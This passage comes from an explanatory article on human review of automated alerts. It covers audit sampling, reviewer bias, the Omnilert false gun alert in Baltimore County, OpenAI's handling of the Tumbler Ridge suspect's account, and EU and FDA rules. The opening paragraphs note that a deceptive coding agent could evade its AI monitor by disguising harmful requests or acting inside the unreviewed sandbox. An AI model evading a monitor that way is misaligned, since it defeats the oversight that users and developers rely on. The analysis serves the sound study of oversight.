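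OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, and needed no approval. The other 720 went to a second AI agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them, so the user had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

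In tests with artificial examples, the second agent refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't be relied on to stop an agent deliberately hiding its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or act within the sandbox, where the second agent doesn't review actions.

### Checking the cases that nobody reviewed

When a system clears a case without review, the organisation doesn't learn what a reviewer would have found. Some misses become obvious later. A faulty software change may cause an outage within hours, and a missed cancer may cause symptoms within two years. Others, such as stolen data or fraud, may never be discovered. If the organisation then retrains the system on records that count every cleared case as harmless, the system will learn to repeat its mistakes.

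The remedy is for people to review a random sample of the cleared cases. If a share *m* of these cases are really hazards, and reviewers recognise every one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3 / *m*. In practice, the sample has to be larger because reviewers miss some hazards. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had found a little over 60% of the cancers that the software would have cleared. In the table, 0.12% and 0.26% are the shares of cleared mammograms with cancer at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20.

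| Hazards among cleared cases | Sample if reviewers find every hazard | Sample if reviewers find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.26% | 1,150 | 1,900 |
| 0.12% | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

Finding one missed hazard shows that the system misses some, but gives little indication of how many. Suppose a screening service expects 0.12% of the cases it samples to be cancers and wants to know if the rate has risen to 0.26%. In a sample of 8,000, perfect reviewers would find about 10 cancers at the lower rate and 21 at the higher one. If the service investigates whenever they find 16 or more, it will detect the higher rate nearly nine times in ten. If the rate is still 0.12%, the chance of a needless investigation is about 4%.

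Reading an audit sample of 8,000 mammograms takes about 160 hours at 50 an hour. That is almost a fifth of the time saved by clearing 41,127 mammograms, but only 2% of the time saved by clearing 400,000, because the sample size needed hardly depends on how many cases the system clears. Small hospitals could save work by pooling their audits if they use the same system on similar patients.

An organisation can find more misses for the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where hazards are usually more common. It then has to weight the results, so if reviewers check one in ten cases near the threshold and one in 100 elsewhere, each hazard they find near the threshold counts as ten and each one elsewhere counts as 100. They still need to check some cases with very low scores, because the system's most confident mistakes will be among them.

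The reviewers should not know which cases the system has cleared. If they do, they may give those cases only a quick look, as the German radiologists may have done with mammograms tagged as normal. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work, without scores or labels, makes them more likely to find what the system missed.

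## Checking an alert before acting on it, and what the law requires

Organisations can audit cleared cases to find hazards that the system missed. They can also have someone check each alert before anyone acts on it, to stop the false ones. That reviewer is in effect a second detector, with their own sensitivity and specificity.

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 300 had the hazard, and the lower threshold produced 180 true alerts and 970 false ones. Suppose a reviewer examines every alert and correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones.

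| | Alerts | Confirmed | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Harmless cases | 970 | 97 | 873 |

Review raises the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real hazards, from 16% to 63% (162 of 259). Sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% because the reviewer dismisses 18 real hazards. Another 120 hazards raised no alert, so the reviewer never sees them. The reviewer confirms 90% of the real hazards that raise an alert and 10% of the false alarms, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of a hazard by 9, from about 1:5.4 to 1.7:1.

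Reviewing alerts works better here than raising the threshold, which left 120 true alerts and 291 false ones. The reviewer keeps 42 more true alerts and lets through a third as many false ones by using evidence that the score did not include. The 1,150 reviews take about 96 hours at five minutes each.

A hospital can recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the first threshold and having the reviewer screen out the extra false alarms. With the same detector, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of hazards would give about 240 true alerts and 2,200 false ones. The reviewer would confirm 216 of the true alerts and 220 of the false ones, for an overall sensitivity of 72% and a PPV of about 50%. The review would take about 200 hours, and the reviewer would have to stay equally careful throughout.

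### When the reviewer's errors follow the system's

These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. But reviewers know that the system has raised an alert, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some will lean towards confirming it. Suppose the reviewer confirms some share of alerts without judging them and is 90% accurate on the rest.

| Share confirmed without judgement | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | PPV | Overall sensitivity |
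|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 162 | 97 | 63% | 54% |
| 10% | 164 | 184 | 47% | 55% |
| 30% | 167 | 359 | 32% | 56% |
| 50% | 171 | 534 | 24% | 57% |
| 100% | 180 | 970 | 16% | 60% |

A reviewer who accepts three in ten alerts without checking them halves the positive predictive value. Sensitivity rises slightly, so a hospital that tracked only missed hazards would think the review was improving.

Reviewers can also dismiss alerts too readily. Someone who has seen hundreds of false alerts and dismisses half of them unread would confirm 81 true alerts and about 49 false ones. The PPV would still be 63%, but the overall sensitivity would be only 27%. The hospital would have to re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts to notice this.

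A reviewer who ignores the score can still repeat the system's errors if both use the same evidence. A camera frame in which a phone looks like a pistol may fool both the software and the reviewer. False alerts are also the harmless cases that look most like hazards, so a reviewer who recognises 90% of harmless images in general may recognise far fewer of these. A live view from another camera, or a call to someone on the spot, adds more information than a second look at the same picture.

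Whoever makes the final decision should take the score into account, but only once. If a reviewer confirms an alert partly because the score was 90%, a police officer who then hears both the score and the confirmation may treat them as separate pieces of evidence. Reviewers can avoid this double counting by recording their judgement of the image before they see the score.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

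On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The county's schools use software made by Omnilert that searches security camera images for guns. It flagged what Allen was holding, and police officers arrived and drew their guns on him. According to a lawsuit that he and three friends filed in November 2026, the officers handcuffed and searched all four.

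Before the police came, Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it to school and police officials (Matthews, *What is Omnilert?*, 2026). Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed.

- At 7:04 p.m., the alert went out for review.
- By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school-safety facilitator with the county police had looked at it and cancelled it.
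- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The company's reviewers therefore missed the false alarm, but the district's reviewers correctly rejected it within two minutes. Police still came because the principal acted on the original alert. Under the district's rules, only its safety office validates alerts and notifies the police, while principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations for their information.

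Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

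Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The procedure required an alert to pass two reviews in a row before anyone called the police, but in practice any recipient could start a police response, so one person's mistake could undo a correct cancellation. If each of the 15 recipients had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing on a cancelled alert by mistake, about 15 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts would reach the police. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023.

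The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Training only helps if a worried person remembers the procedure. A safer design would replace the image with a cancellation notice at the same link, or withhold the alert from building staff until the safety office had validated it. Withholding it would delay the warning to people inside the building if the gun were real, though in this case by no more than two minutes.

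The investigation also found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required notifying the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the district's alerts false positives. Matthews points out that this claim goes further than the inspector general's findings, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

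According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. That figure is unlikely to be a calibrated probability. If even one in ten of the forwarded alerts had accurate scores that high, about 9% of all forwarded alerts would have involved real guns. Unless most of those guns belonged to people allowed to carry them, such as police officers, far more than 1% of the alerts would have required a call to the police.

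When so few alerts are real, even an excellent reviewer cannot be sure from an image that a threat is real. If 1% of forwarded alerts are real, and a reviewer recognises 95% of real guns and 99% of harmless objects, a confirmed alert still has only about an even chance of being real. Those odds justify locking a door or looking through another camera. Whether they justify sending officers who expect an armed person depends on how dangerous their arrival would be for someone holding a harmless object, such as a bag of chips.

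Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Both can be true of a detector with a low threshold, which relies on people to catch its false alarms. The inspector general found that the software had shown no racial bias. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, disagrees with that finding. He also questioned whether the principal would have called the authorities about white students. Testing the software cannot answer that question, because it is about how a person responded to the alert.

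### A flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the second case, reviewers examined an alert and did not tell the police. Police said that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring it to police.

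O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence why the company closed an account without referring it to law enforcement. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it. They concluded that it broke the rules, so OpenAI closed it, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

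The two decisions had different thresholds because a mistaken referral can do more harm than a mistaken ban. A user who is banned by mistake loses an account but can appeal. A mistaken referral exposes private conversations and may bring police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. By the cost formula, a referral should need a higher probability of violence than a ban. But the "credible and imminent" threshold has two conditions, and an attack that is likely but months away would not meet the second.

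British Columbia disputes that the reviewers made the decision. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting police and that Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. In the lawsuit, the allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and the failure came afterwards, as it did in Baltimore County.

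Outsiders have been unable to judge the decision without the conversations. In September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to hand them over. A California judge ordered their release on 5 December, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

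OpenAI had loosened its criteria by O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026. Reviewers no longer need a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack if there are other signs that violence may be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

The change came "several months" before the letter, but the letter does not mention anyone re-examining accounts that reviewers had already closed. A lower threshold normally applies only to new cases. An organisation that lowers its threshold could also search its recent decisions for cases that would now qualify, starting with those that fell just short of the old one.

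The ban did not end the suspect's use of ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the suspect's name became public. Closing an account can therefore leave a company knowing less about someone it considers dangerous, while that person remains free to act.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Automated tools flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk in more depth using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Each stage takes more time per case and gathers more evidence than the one before, which suits an action as serious as a police referral. But a real threat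 can be dismissed at any stage. If four stages each passed on 90% of the real threats they received, and their errors were independent, only 66% would reach the police.

### Why one outcome is a poor test of a threshold

An alert threshold looks too high after a missed threat ends in disaster and too low after a false alarm brings an armed response. Omnilert faces both complaints. Besides the Maryland lawsuit over a bag of chips, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing the company because its software allegedly failed to detect the attacker's handgun. No court has established those allegations. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the software to miss more guns, and lowering it would have the opposite effect. The Nashville suit also blames limits on camera placement, lighting and distance, and changing the threshold would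 not help the software detect a gun that the camera does not show.

A well-chosen threshold still produces bad outcomes. If reviewers correctly put the risk at 5% in each of 1,000 cases and the threshold for action is 10%, they will act on none of them, and about 50 will turn out to be hazards. In each of those 50, the decision not to act will look like a mistake to anyone who examines only that case.

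If OpenAI's reviewers had seen 1,000 accounts much like the Tumbler Ridge suspect's, and one of the users went on to kill, referring all of them would have sent police the names of 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. This is worthwhile if failing to stop the attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless referral. If a referral prevents only one attack in four, the ratio has to be about 4,000. Many people would accept either ratio for a mass shooting if the referral led to a conversation at the door, but fewer would if it led to an armed raid. If there were only ten such accounts, the ratios would fall to 9 and 36. The actual number of accounts is not public.

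OpenAI's published figures do not allow a better estimate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for its count, which averages more than two referrals a day. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered but did not refer, what police found when they followed up on referrals, and how many users in each group later became violent. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

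A single case can still expose a fault unrelated to the threshold. The Baltimore County case showed that a cancellation could fail to reach the person about to act on the alert, which would be worth fixing at any false-alarm rate. The Tumbler Ridge case showed that a banned user could return unnoticed.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of the people checking

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,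 authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a watchlist, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The table applies a two-person rule to the 1,150 patient alerts, assuming that each reviewer is 90% accurate and that their errors are independent.

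| | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | PPV | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 162 | 97 | 63% | 54% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 146 | 10 | 94% | 49% |
| Two reviewers, either can confirm | 178 | 184 | 49% | 59% |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm an alert suits decisions such as arrests, where acting on a false match does serious harm. Letting either reviewer confirm it suits cases where a miss is worse and the next step is mild. Some breast-screening services, for example, use a second reader to find cancers the first one missed. The two reviewers need to judge separately. If the second sees the first one's confirmations and accepts half of them without judging, 53 false alerts get through instead of 10, and the PPV is 74% instead of 94%.

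Article 14's duty on automation bias is weaker, because awareness of the bias does not reliably prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. The article also sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors overseers must catch.

### How the FDA treats alerts that leave no time to check

In its guidance on decision support, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a clinician can review a recommendation when deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. The guidance does not cover how a hospital should review an alert. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. Another is that the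 software does not analyse medical images or signals.

Time-critical alerts generally fall outside this exemption, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to examine the reasoning and is more likely to follow the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts staff as an example of a device. It treated software that produces a risk score for a specific disease similarly.

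The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient about software that gives a single output, including some risk scores. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Time-critical software is still not exempt. A score for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which a doctor can discuss with a patient next week, is therefore more likely to avoid enforcement than one that warns of sepsis within four hours.

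An operator can review the basis for an alert without having independent evidence of whether it is correct. The measurements displayed with each San Diego sepsis alert help a nurse catch an obvious error, such as a temperature of 14°C, but if the numbers look normal, rereading them adds little to the calculation, and the nurse learns much more by examining the patient. The reasons a system gives can also mislead, as the language model's sources seem to have done in the dermatology study.

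### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad.

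Green's second objection is that such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that person, who may have had little chance of catching the error. The Baltimore County case has some of these features. Omnilert says in its defence that its software forwarded a possible threat for human review, and the district responded by retraining its staff. But the reviewers caught the error, so the case does not support the claim that people can't catch an algorithm's errors.

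Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve that justification.

Others accept much of the evidence but think good design can make oversight effective. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. These conditions can help identify what to fix. Baltimore County's safety officials knew enough to cancel the alert but lacked the power to stop everyone who had received it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to analyse how well people detect a system's errors, treating the overseer's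 performance as measurable.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether human oversight works. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but practice with an aid's wrong diagnoses made people check it more thoroughly, and air traffic controllers handled conflicts well despite many false alerts. Oversight seems to depend on whether reviewers have time, independent evidence and practice with failures. A law that requires only a human reviewer doesn't guarantee any of these.

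Green and his critics would both want evidence that a particular arrangement works. They differ more over what should happen without that evidence. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the algorithm. Someone more optimistic might allow a limited trial with close monitoring, because nobody can measure how reviewers perform on real cases until they have handled some.

Some of the evidence is easy to collect. If an organisation plants 50 false alerts among real ones, a reviewer with 90% specificity will confirm about five of them and one with 60% specificity about 20, a difference too large to put down to chance. Planting real hazards would measure sensitivity in the same way. But Baltimore County's safety office would have done well on a test of the reviewers alone, because it cancelled the alert correctly. To find the fault, the district would have had to forewarn the police and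 run a drill in which the safety office cancelled a planted alert and observers checked whether any other recipient still reported it.
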